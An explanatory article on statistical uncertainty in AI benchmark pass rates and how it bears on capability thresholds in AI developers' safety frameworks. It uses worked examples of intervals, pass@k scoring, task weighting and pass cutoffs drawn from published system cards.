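# Statistical uncertainty in benchmark pass rates and in AI capability thresholds

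## Pass rates, nested test suites and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a declared level of ability at which an AI developer or a regulator must act, usually by strengthening a model's safeguards. Developers often judge whether a model has reached a threshold by its pass rate, the share of its attempts at a set of test tasks that succeed. The pass rate only estimates what the model can do, because any test has a limited number of tasks and attempts. A second evaluation would give a somewhat different number, and that difference can determine whether the developer has to act if the model is close to a threshold.

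Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the language models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 set such a threshold on 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked collection of real software problems from Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a description of a bug and the relevant code and writes a fix, which automatic tests then check. Anthropic kept only the valid problems estimated to take an engineer more than an hour. To reach the threshold, a model needed a pass rate above 50%, or more than 21 problems, averaged over 10 runs through the whole set. Claude Opus 4 averaged 16.6 problems (39.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 15.4 (36.7%), and Anthropic reported both as below the threshold.

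Anthropic printed no interval beside either score, although it printed margins elsewhere in the same card. Claude Opus 4, for example, gave harmless responses to 98.43% (± 0.30%) of a set of harmful requests, though the table's caption does not define the ±. That test used tens of thousands of prompts. The margin would be much larger for the test with 42 problems, and without it a reader cannot tell how large a gap of 10.5 percentage points is relative to the statistical uncertainty.

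### What crossing a threshold obliges a developer to do

Anthropic ran the 42 problems as part of its testing under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. The version then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards would leave meaningfully more risk and the company needs to move to a stricter standard. Anthropic numbers these standards as AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needs the ASL-3 standards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model by non-state attackers. A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic also needs ASL-3 security, and a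 written case that the company has identified and mitigated the risks of a model pursuing misaligned goals.

Anthropic used the 42 problems to test for a checkpoint, a warning level set before the full research threshold. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do, without help, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard or be close to it. The company also committed to sharing an update on its progress and beginning tests for the full research threshold.

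Under the policy, Anthropic treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 met the weapons threshold, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Uncertainty alone can therefore trigger the requirement for safeguards, and an evaluator who understates the uncertainty may wrongly exempt the developer from that requirement.

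Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks of the same type, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some frameworks attach safeguards to each threshold, while others require a second assessment of whether the remaining risk is acceptable with safeguards in place. The Forum recommends accounting for statistical uncertainty when analyzing test results.

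On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming model Astra might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold of its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it concluded that Astra met the threshold. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. The designation requires stronger safeguards. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

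Companies have written most of these obligations themselves and can rewrite them. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began to revise its framework in August 2026. Laws can also set thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites California's SB 53 as an example of a law that may define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, and the company deals with such requirements in separate documents. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman propose limits common to all developers, and want companies to prove that their safeguards are sufficient each time a model is about to pass one. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation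 of a text, along with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories. Comparing pass rates has its own difficulty, because the same percentage can come from very different sets of results.

### The layers of the data

The smallest unit is the trial, one attempt by a model at one task, which ends in a pass or a fail. A task is one problem with its own pass criterion. Evaluators usually run several trials of each task because a language model's output varies between attempts. Tasks fall into groups, such as problems from one codebase. The invented suite below has four tasks from two codebases and five trials of each task, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

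| Codebase | Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Task pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| First | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Second | C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Second | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | Run pass rate | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 25% | **45%** |

The model passed 9 of 20 trials, or 45%. Statisticians call such data nested because each trial belongs to a task and each task belongs to a group. Each run includes one trial of every task, so it spans all the groups.

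Trials of the same task tend to have the same result. A model that passes task A in run 1 will probably pass it again in run 2. The 20 trials therefore reveal less about the model's ability on other software tasks than one trial at each of 20 different tasks would. If a model always passed tasks A and B and always failed C and D, every run would score exactly 50%, but even a thousand runs would show the evaluator how the model does on only four tasks. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 passed 166 of 420 trials, which came from 10 complete runs of 42 tasks. Those tasks came from a smaller number of Python projects. Problems from one project share code and conventions, so a model that solves one is more likely to solve others from the same project.

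The run pass rates in the bottom row range from 25% to 75%. Every run used the same four tasks, so this spread reflects only chance variation between attempts. Reporting it as the uncertainty of the 45% would be a mistake, because it leaves out the chance variation in which tasks were included in the suite.

Some tests have only one layer, repeated trials of a single task. For the same checkpoint, Anthropic also had models write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, with a threshold of success in 20% of trials. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials (32.6%) and Claude Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (27.6%), so both exceeded the threshold. More trials would make the estimated pass rate on that task more precise, but they would not measure performance on other tasks.

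All these layers sit within a setup, which consists of the model version, prompts, tools and budget. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training and, where possible, ran each with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Testing this way produces several tables like the one above for a single suite, and the evaluator has to decide which one the threshold refers to.

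### Standard errors, intervals and bounds

The basic tools are easiest to see where there is no nesting. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from a very large pool, gives the model one trial at each, and counts 41 passes. The estimate is 41%. Another 100 tasks might have given 37% or 46%. The standard error is the typical size of this movement around the true value, and for independent trials the formula is

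√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) = 0.049,

where p is the pass rate and n the number of trials. The standard error is thus 4.9 percentage points. Because n stands under a square root, the evaluator would need four times as many trials to halve it.

A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because the estimate falls within that distance of the true value in about 95% of repeated evaluations. With an estimate of 41% and a standard error of 4.9 points, the interval runs from 31.4% to 50.6%. The 95% is how often the method succeeds over many uses. If many evaluators each drew 100 fresh tasks and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true pass rate, but no evaluator would know whether theirs did.

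Coverage is the percentage of confidence intervals that contain the true value, and it can be well below the stated 95%. Nesting is a common reason. If an evaluator treats repeated trials of the same tasks as independent, and the resulting standard error is half as large as it should be, the "95%" interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. The simple formula is also unreliable when there are few trials or the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For task D in the table, which had no passes in five trials, it gives a standard error of zero, even though five failures don't prove that the model can never succeed.

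The interval above allows for error in both directions, but a threshold decision often concerns only one. To rule a capability out, the evaluator needs to know how high the true pass rate could plausibly be. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 41% + 1.645 × 4.9 points, or 49.1%. The multiplier is smaller than in the two-sided interval because the whole 5% risk of error is at one end, rather than 2.5% at each. To rule a capability in, the evaluator would use the one-sided lower bound, which is 32.9%.

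For the same 41 passes, the two-sided interval extends above the 50% threshold, but the one-sided upper bound is below it. An evaluator who chooses between them after seeing the data can therefore determine the conclusion.

### Choices that change a verdict

Such details matter more as scores approach the threshold, as the scores of Claude models did. In later system cards, Anthropic kept the 50% rule but counted 45 valid problems instead of 42, which raised the threshold from 21 problems to 22.5. Anthropic published the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 soon after.

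| Model | Average solved | Pass rate | Points below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 10.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.24 of 45 | 47.2% | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 1.8 |

None of these scores has an uncertainty interval. An average over exactly 10 complete runs can have only one decimal place, so Claude Opus 4.6's score of 21.24 must come from a different number of runs or from runs with some trials missing. Anthropic did not report the number of trials. The verdict mattered little by then, because the company had already fulfilled the duties that came with the checkpoint. Its July 2026 policy no longer specifies in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

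Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short of the threshold by 0.8 of a problem. With a gap this small, the verdict can depend on the choice of target quantity, interval method and decision rule, even if every pass and fail stays the same.

The target quantity, the true value that the pass rate is meant to estimate, may be the model's true pass rate on exactly the problems in the suite or on the wider class of tasks that the suite samples. NIST, the US standards institute, calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and holds that they need different methods for quantifying uncertainty. Anthropic's wording supports either reading. The checkpoint concerned a wide range of two-to-eight-hour tasks, which suggests the wider class, but the threshold itself referred to a pass rate "on these 42 problems". Chance in which tasks were included in the suite adds uncertainty only if the target is the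 pass rate on the wider class.

Even after an evaluator has chosen which pass rate to estimate, different interval methods give different widths. Applying the formula for independent trials to the 20 trials in the invented table gives a standard error of 11 points. An evaluator who wants the pass rate on the wider class of tasks would treat the four task pass rates as the data instead, which gives a standard error of 22 points.

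The decision rule specifies what to conclude from the estimate and its interval. Anthropic's rule for the SWE-bench problems compared only the average with 50%, so 49.9% would count as below the threshold and 50.1% as above it, however wide the interval. The company applied the same kind of rule to a suite of AI research tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, just above the threshold of 0.6. Under a stricter rule, a capability might be ruled out only when the interval's upper bound is below the threshold. A rule can also allow an undecided result. In one of Anthropic's virology tests for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a score below 50% rules the capability out, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between calls for further evaluation.

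## Deciding which pass rate the threshold is about

A rule such as "above 50%" does not specify which tasks the 50% covers, how repeated trials of one task combine into a score, how much weight each task gets, or how good the work must be to pass. Each of these choices changes the true value that the evaluator is trying to estimate, so the evaluator has to settle them before calculating an interval.

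### Fixed-suite and population pass rates

The fixed-suite pass rate is the model's true pass rate on only the tasks in the suite, such as Anthropic's 42 software problems. The population pass rate is its true pass rate on the wider class of tasks that the suite represents. These correspond to benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, as defined in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3).

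More trials average out the chance variation in the model's attempts, but not the chance variation in which tasks the suite contains, which affects only the population pass rate. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula. Suppose the suite has M tasks drawn at random, with N trials of each, and let ρ be the model's true pass rate on one task. The variance of the measured pass rate around the population pass rate is

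v / M + q / (N × M),

where v is the variance of ρ between tasks and q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ), the chance variation in a single trial. Only the part with q applies to the fixed-suite pass rate, and it shrinks toward zero as N grows. The part with v does not contain N at all, so only more tasks can reduce it.

In a worked example, Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with true pass rates drawn evenly from the range between 0% and 100%, which makes v equal to 1/12 and q equal to 1/6. Taking the square root of the variance gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

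| Trials per task | Total trials | Fixed-suite standard error | Population standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9.1 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 | 6.5 |

Suppose a model scores 45% with 100 trials per task, against a threshold of 50%. For the fixed suite, the score is more than five standard errors below the threshold, so the evaluator can be confident that the model has not crossed it. For the population, it is less than one standard error below, so the result is inconclusive. Running 18,000 more trials on the same tasks would barely reduce the population standard error, but doubling the suite to 40 tasks, with only 20 trials of each, would reduce it to 4.8 points.

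The formula assumes that the tasks are an independent sample from the population, but benchmark authors rarely choose tasks that way. Anthropic, for example, selected its 42 problems by their estimated difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different sampling model, and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

The choice also affects comparisons between models. NIST's *New Report*, which announces AI 800-3, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It leaves the choice to evaluators but says they should state it.

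A suite can be useful even if its results do not extend to other tasks. Johnson and Abshire (2026), in *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize*, tested language models that operate X-ray microscopes. They ran 53 tests a total of 1,949 times across 105 configurations, which differed in the model, the number of cooperating agents, the documents available to them and other settings. The tests ranged from moving a single axis to completing whole imaging and measurement workflows. They were useful for checking that a system could do what it was supposed to, catching faults after software changes and comparing configurations directly.

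Johnson and Abshire then trained a statistical model to predict whether a run would pass. They measured its accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen passing run above a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best predictor scored about 0.78 for new configurations on familiar tests, but only 0.55 for tests it had never seen. It had mostly learned which tests were easy. The link between configuration and success did not transfer to new tests, which is a narrower failure than a pass rate that does not carry over to new tasks. The data were also uneven, because not every configuration ran every test. Still, a suite's results may not support the claim that its best configuration is also best across the wider population of tasks.

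Most capability thresholds concern the population of tasks, because the harm they guard against would come from tasks outside the suite. A developer can still define a threshold on the fixed suite. Other evaluators with the same tasks and setup could then reproduce the pass rate as closely as they liked, without assuming anything about how the tasks were sampled. But the developer would need a separate argument that success on those tasks indicates the capability, and the interval around the fixed-suite pass rate would not support that argument. The fixed-suite pass rate is the natural choice when the suite contains everything that matters, such as all the checks a microscope controller must pass before use.

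### Combining repeated trials of a task

With several trials of each task, the evaluator can score a task in at least four ways. The mean pass rate is the chance that a single trial passes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k pass. A majority score is the chance that more than half of k trials pass. For a task with true pass rate ρ and independent trials,

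pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ and pass^k = ρᵏ.

The majority score is the sum of C(k, j) × ρʲ × (1 − ρ)ᵏ⁻ʲ over every whole number j greater than k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k.

The evaluator does not know ρ and has only c passes in N trials. The usual estimators consider every possible set of k trials among the N recorded ones and count how many sets meet the condition:

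- pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(N, k)
- majority of k: the sum over j > k/2 of C(c, j) × C(N − c, k − j) / C(N, k)

These estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated evaluations their average equals the true value. They need at least k recorded trials. Applied to the invented suite of four tasks with five trials each, and with k = 3, they give:

| Task | Passes | Mean pass rate | Pass@3 | Majority of 3 | Pass^3 |
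|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 3 of 5 | 60% | 100% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 1 of 5 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Suite average** | | **45%** | **65%** | **42.5%** | **27.5%** |

Five trials contain ten different sets of three. Task B had only two failures, so every set includes at least one pass. Seven of the ten sets have at least two passes, and one has three. With the same 20 results, the whole suite would exceed a 50% threshold under pass@3 but fall short under the other three scores.

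Milletarì and Kundu show that putting the observed pass rate into the formula in place of ρ overestimates pass^k on average, because it in effect counts some trials more than once as if they were fresh attempts. For a task with a true pass rate of 50%, the true pass^3 is 12.5%, but with five trials this estimate averages 20%. For the same reason, the substitution underestimates pass@3, giving 80% on average instead of 87.5%.

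Applying the formula to the mean pass rate for the whole suite causes a larger error. The invented suite has a mean pass rate of 45%, which gives 1 − 0.55³, or 83%, far above the 65% in the table. This shortcut treats all the tasks as equally difficult, although three more attempts will barely help a model that cannot solve task D. The evaluator should compute the score for each task and then average the scores.

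### Anthropic's five-task rule

An early Anthropic rule shows how much the scoring of repeated trials can matter. The first version of the company's scaling policy, in effect from 19 September 2023, included a threshold for early signs that a model could replicate itself and survive without human help. When Anthropic evaluated Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it used five tasks and set the threshold at passing 50% of them, which in practice meant three. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least 1 of 10 attempts. Anthropic has since replaced this rule.

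Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success at every attempt on every task. The chance that all 10 attempts at a task fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 34.9%, so the model passes the task with probability 65.1%. The chance of passing at least three of the five tasks is then

10 × 0.651³ × 0.349² + 5 × 0.651⁴ × 0.349 + 0.651⁵ = 0.336 + 0.314 + 0.117 = 0.767.

A model that fails nine times out of ten would cross the line with a probability of about 77%. The same calculation for other rates gives:

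| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of passing one task | Chance of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 4.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 32.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 76.7% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 99.0% |

The middle column is the model's true pass@10. If the rule is meant to measure pass@10, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt is truly below 50%, and one with a 10% chance is truly above it. The rule would wrongly flag the weaker model about a third of the time and miss the stronger one almost a quarter of the time. With exactly 10 attempts per task, each task adds either 0 or 1 to the score, so the result on five tasks is coarse. A model that succeeds on about 6.7% of attempts has an even chance of crossing the threshold.

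IAPS, an AI policy think tank, quotes one wording of the rule in *Responsible Scaling* as "at least 10% pass rate (i.e. succeeding at one in ten attempts)". A model can meet either of these conditions without meeting the other. A model with a true pass rate of exactly 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, and a model with a true pass rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. IAPS objected instead that the threshold was difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

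The rule could also rank models in the opposite order from their mean pass rates. A model that always solved two of the five tasks and never the others would have a mean pass rate of 40% but would never cross the threshold. The model with a 5% chance on every task would cross it in about a third of evaluations.

According to Stein-Perlman (2025) in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic accepted a single success because it reasoned that if a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, developers can probably raise its success rate a long way with little effort. On that view, an occasional success is a warning about what the model could do after a little more training.

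An experiment by Milletarì and Kundu gives this some support. They tested a language model on 507 business tasks, such as handling bookings and insurance, before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The mean pass rate, averaged over the five areas of business, rose from about 52% to 61%. The difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant, and the two versions were almost indistinguishable in pass@20. Training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes, which is the kind of improvement Anthropic expected. But results from one model on one benchmark cannot establish how easily training turns a 10% success rate into a high one, and Milletarì and Kundu stress that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can achieve after training.

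Anthropic later switched to the mean of 10 runs for the threshold on its main software test, which has 42 problems. Under the earlier rule, a model would have reached the threshold with only one success in 10 attempts on each of 21 problems.

The five-task rule also prompted a dispute about which tasks it covered. The policy set its threshold at a 50% success rate on "the tasks" in its appendix. The appendix called the five tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change, and said Anthropic wanted simpler precursors to full autonomous replication, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic's 2024 evaluation report then described 50% of the five tasks as a "yellow line", a warning level below the "red line" of the dangerous capability itself. One commenter on *Anthropic Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy* found this confusing, because the yellow-line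 tests looked like what the policy had treated as the threshold.

A critic in an online forum accused Anthropic of quietly turning its threshold into a mere warning. An Anthropic employee replied that a yellow line was the score above which the company could no longer rule out the red-line capability. Another reader concluded from the documents that the policy's threshold applied to any suitable tasks of the type described, while the yellow line applied to the five specific tasks. The critic withdrew the accusation, and Anthropic acknowledged that its policy had been ambiguous.

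That reader took the threshold to be about a population pass rate and the yellow line to be about a fixed-suite pass rate. Five tasks are far too few to estimate the first from the second. Even if Anthropic had drawn the five at random and known for certain which of them a model could do, the estimated share of similar tasks it could do would have a standard error of up to 22 percentage points.

### Whether a user could recognize the successful attempt

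Stein-Perlman argues that pass@k captures a model's real usefulness better than the pass rate on a single attempt, because users can often try many times or easily pick the best of several outputs. Someone who asks for a program that breaks into a computer system can run each version and keep the one that works. For them, a model that succeeds once in 10 attempts may be almost as useful as one that succeeds every time, provided that attempts take little time and money and failures go unnoticed.

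Stein-Perlman gives an example from Google DeepMind, which had only one test of a model's ability to do AI research. The model scored about 0.15 when allowed a single attempt, and about 0.72 when the company later recalculated the score to allow several. For any threshold between these two scores, the model would fall below it with one attempt and above it with several. Stein-Perlman also objects that OpenAI and Anthropic still allowed only one attempt on such tasks.

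Anthropic considered the mean score on its creative-biology test more faithful than the best of 30 attempts, because the answers are hard to verify and a hypothetical attacker could not tell which of the 30 were correct. The test, made by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, asks for unusual knowledge of the kind needed to engineer harmless biological agents. It is a weak indicator of whether a model could help develop new biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 had a mean score of 0.45 ± 0.08, which rose to 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.74.

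That reasoning holds only if the attacker has no way to check the answers. An expert might reject most of the wrong ones, and a laboratory could test several candidates, so the useful success rate for some attackers would lie between the mean and the best of 30. Anthropic had no clear threshold for this test when it evaluated Claude Opus 4. Instead, it treated performance similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as weak evidence against a dangerous capability. It compared the models' means, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's was 0.41 ± 0.1.

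The two scores for Claude Opus 4 also show that its ability was uneven across questions. If each answer were either right or wrong and every question had a 45% chance of success, the model would almost certainly solve all of them within 30 attempts each. Under the same right-or-wrong scoring, a score of 0.81 would mean that the model failed all 30 attempts on nearly a fifth of the questions and averaged about 56% on the rest.

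An evaluator who chooses pass@k has to fix k, since the score can only rise with more attempts. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a pass@10 of 40%, a pass@30 of 79% and a pass@100 of 99%. The value of k should reflect how many attempts the user could realistically make and check. Without such a limit, any task with a success rate above zero eventually counts as solved. The mean pass rate doesn't depend on k, so evaluators who run different numbers of trials can compare their results directly.

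Pass^k suits work where one failure spoils the result or nobody is there to notice it. Anthropic described its software checkpoint as the ability to "reliably complete a majority of tasks" of a certain length, and "reliably" suggests a measure closer to pass^k than to the mean the company used. If the concern is misuse, though, a low pass^k is poor evidence of safety. A model that succeeds in 80% of attempts has a pass^10 of only 11%, but occasional failures would hardly hinder an attacker.

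A majority score suits a user who cannot check answers but can compare them and accepts the most common one. If more than half the attempts give the correct answer, that user will choose it. The correct answer can also win with less than half of the votes when the wrong answers differ, so the majority score is a conservative estimate of how often voting gives the correct answer. The score moves pass rates further from 50%. With five attempts, a pass rate of 60% becomes 68%, and 40% becomes 32%. Voting makes little sense for long computer programs because two correct solutions rarely look the same.

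Anthropic used different methods for different tests. In the system card where it defended the mean for creative biology, it also reported the best of five attempts on one long virology task (0.83 for Claude Opus 4) and pass@5 on another (0.72). Neither score measures the same quantity as the creative-biology mean.

### Weights for tasks and groups

The average over a suite also depends on how much each task counts. Milletarì and Kundu describe a population of two tasks. A model succeeds 20% of the time on the harder task, which makes up three quarters of the work, and 80% of the time on the easier one. The population pass rate is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 80%, or 35%. A suite that weights the two tasks equally would have a pass rate of 50%, however many trials the evaluator ran.

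Equal weights for tasks are the usual default, but they give large groups more influence than small ones. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, tested AI agents on 77 everyday digital tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 38 of them, or 49.4%:

| Task group | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 16 | 50.0% |
| Comparison | 25 | 36.0% |
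| Planning | 12 | 58.3% |
| Analysis | 11 | 36.4% |
| Building documents and tools | 13 | 76.9% |
| **Equal weight per task** | **77** | **49.4%** |
| **Equal weight per group** | **77** | **51.5%** |

The model did poorly on comparison tasks, which made up almost a third of the suite. Giving each group the same weight reduces their influence and raises the average by about two points. Huang and colleagues did not set a capability threshold, but if they had set one at 50%, the model would have reached it only with groups weighted equally. The same is true of two other models in their comparison, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (48.1% by task and 50.9% by group) and GPT-6.1 Sol (49.4% and 50.6%).

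Neither weighting is correct in general. If the threshold concerns the work a model would do in use, the weights should match how common each type of task is. If it concerns a danger that could arise from any one of several skills, an average is a bad summary, because weak results in some groups can keep it low even when the model is strong in another. The mix of tests also matters in the microscopy suite, where 19 of the 53 tests check single actions of the instrument and almost every working configuration passed many of them. Adding more such tests would raise those configurations' pass rates without any change in ability.

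Pooling trials across tasks gives more weight to tasks with more trials, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a model passes 90 of 100 trials on an easy task and 1 of 10 on a hard one. Pooling the trials gives 91 of 110, or 83%, while averaging the two task pass rates gives 50%. Evaluators often lose trials on the hardest tasks, which take longest and are most likely to crash or run out of time. They can avoid the distortion by calculating each task's pass rate first and then applying weights chosen in advance.

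Some thresholds depend on results for individual tasks rather than an average over them. In a test of whether models could design DNA fragments that escape safety screening, Anthropic would have considered the threshold reached if a model fully succeeded for at least one of 10 pathogens. For four sets of biology questions from a benchmark called LAB-Bench, it required performance at or above human level on all four. Claude Opus 4 reached that level on three, so it remained below the threshold. Adding tasks to a suite makes such a threshold easier to reach if one success is enough and harder if the model must succeed on every task, even if the threshold's wording stays the same.

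### The cutoff for a pass

Many tasks produce a graded score, and the evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass. In EverydayBench, a language model judges each part of the agent's work on a scale from 1 to 5, and a weighted average gives an overall score. Huang and colleagues count a task as passed if the overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. They then recalculated the pass rates for 1,463 runs by 19 configurations, with other cutoffs for the overall score:

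| Cutoff for a pass | All 19 configurations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 74.0% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 67.5% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 49.4% |
| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 10.4% |

The work is the same in every row, but the pass rate over all runs falls from 53.86% to 7.38% as the cutoff rises. The ranking of the configurations changes much less. For cutoffs between 75% and 90%, its correlation with the ranking at 85% is at least 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. A somewhat arbitrary cutoff is therefore acceptable for a leaderboard, but not for a capability threshold, which compares the pass rate with a fixed number. Claude Opus 5.5 would be above a 50% threshold with a cutoff of 85% and well below it with a cutoff of 90%.

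The minimum for each part matters far less. Huang and colleagues found that removing it raised the overall pass rate from 31.72% to 32.06%, because work that reaches 85% overall rarely has a seriously deficient part.

A pass rate is most sensitive to the choice of cutoff when many scores lie close to the cutoff, as they did in Anthropic's test of removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic counted a trial as a success if its F1 score was at least 80%. F1 combines the share of removed lines that were duplicates with the share of all duplicates that were removed. Claude Opus 4 reached the cutoff in 32.6% of trials, and its median score was 76.2%. Lowering the cutoff by 3.8 points would have raised its pass rate to about 50%.

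## Computing an interval for repeated trials of one task

In the simplest test, the evaluator runs n trials of a single task, counts x passes and uses the observed pass rate p̂ = x/n to estimate the model's true pass rate p on that task. If the trials are independent and p is the same for all of them, the number of passes follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of exactly x passes is C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

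Anthropic repeatedly tested Claude Opus 4 on one task from the AI evaluation organization METR, removing near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic intended a score below 20% to rule out the software ability in its checkpoint, but the model passed 15 of 46 trials, or 32.6%. Whether a 95% interval around that score includes 20% depends on which of four common methods is used.

### The Wald and Wilson intervals

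Statisticians call the basic interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, the Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n).

The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Claude Opus 4's standard error is 6.9 percentage points, so its interval runs from 19.1% to 46.2% and includes the threshold.

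The theorem guarantees only that, for any fixed true pass rate between 0% and 100%, coverage approaches 95% as the number of trials grows. With few trials, the normal curve can approximate the binomial distribution poorly. The formula also calculates the standard error from the observed pass rate, which may be far from the true one. After one pass in 10 trials, the interval runs from −8.6% to 28.6%, which includes impossible negative rates, and after no passes its width is zero.

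The Wilson interval avoids estimating the standard error from the data. It takes each possible true pass rate p in turn, calculates the standard error that p implies, and keeps p if the observed score is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If Claude Opus 4's true pass rate were 20%, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 46), or 5.9 points. The observed score is 12.6 points, or 2.14 standard errors, above 20%, so the Wilson interval excludes 20%. The Wald method uses a larger standard error of 6.9 points, which makes the same difference 1.82 standard errors, so the Wald interval includes 20%.

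There is no need to test every value of p one by one. Squaring both sides of the inequality gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

If a model passes a task in x of n independent trials, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate is (x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z² / (4n)), where p̂ = x/n and z = 1.96.

For Claude Opus 4, the interval is 20.9% to 47.0%. Its center is 33.9%, slightly above the observed pass rate of 32.6%, because the formula moves the center toward 50%. This shift is larger when there are fewer trials. The limits never go below 0% or above 100%, and the interval keeps some width even if every trial fails. But the formula uses a normal approximation, so it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for every true pass rate.

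### The Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the pass rate at which x or more passes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the pass rate at which x or fewer passes would have a probability of 2.5%. With no passes the lower limit is 0%, and with no failures the upper limit is 100%. For Claude Opus 4, the interval runs from 19.5% to 48.0%.

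This interval includes the 20% threshold because a model with a true pass rate of 20% would have a 3.0% chance of passing 15 or more of 46 trials, slightly above the 2.5% cutoff. That 3.0% is the exact one-sided p-value.

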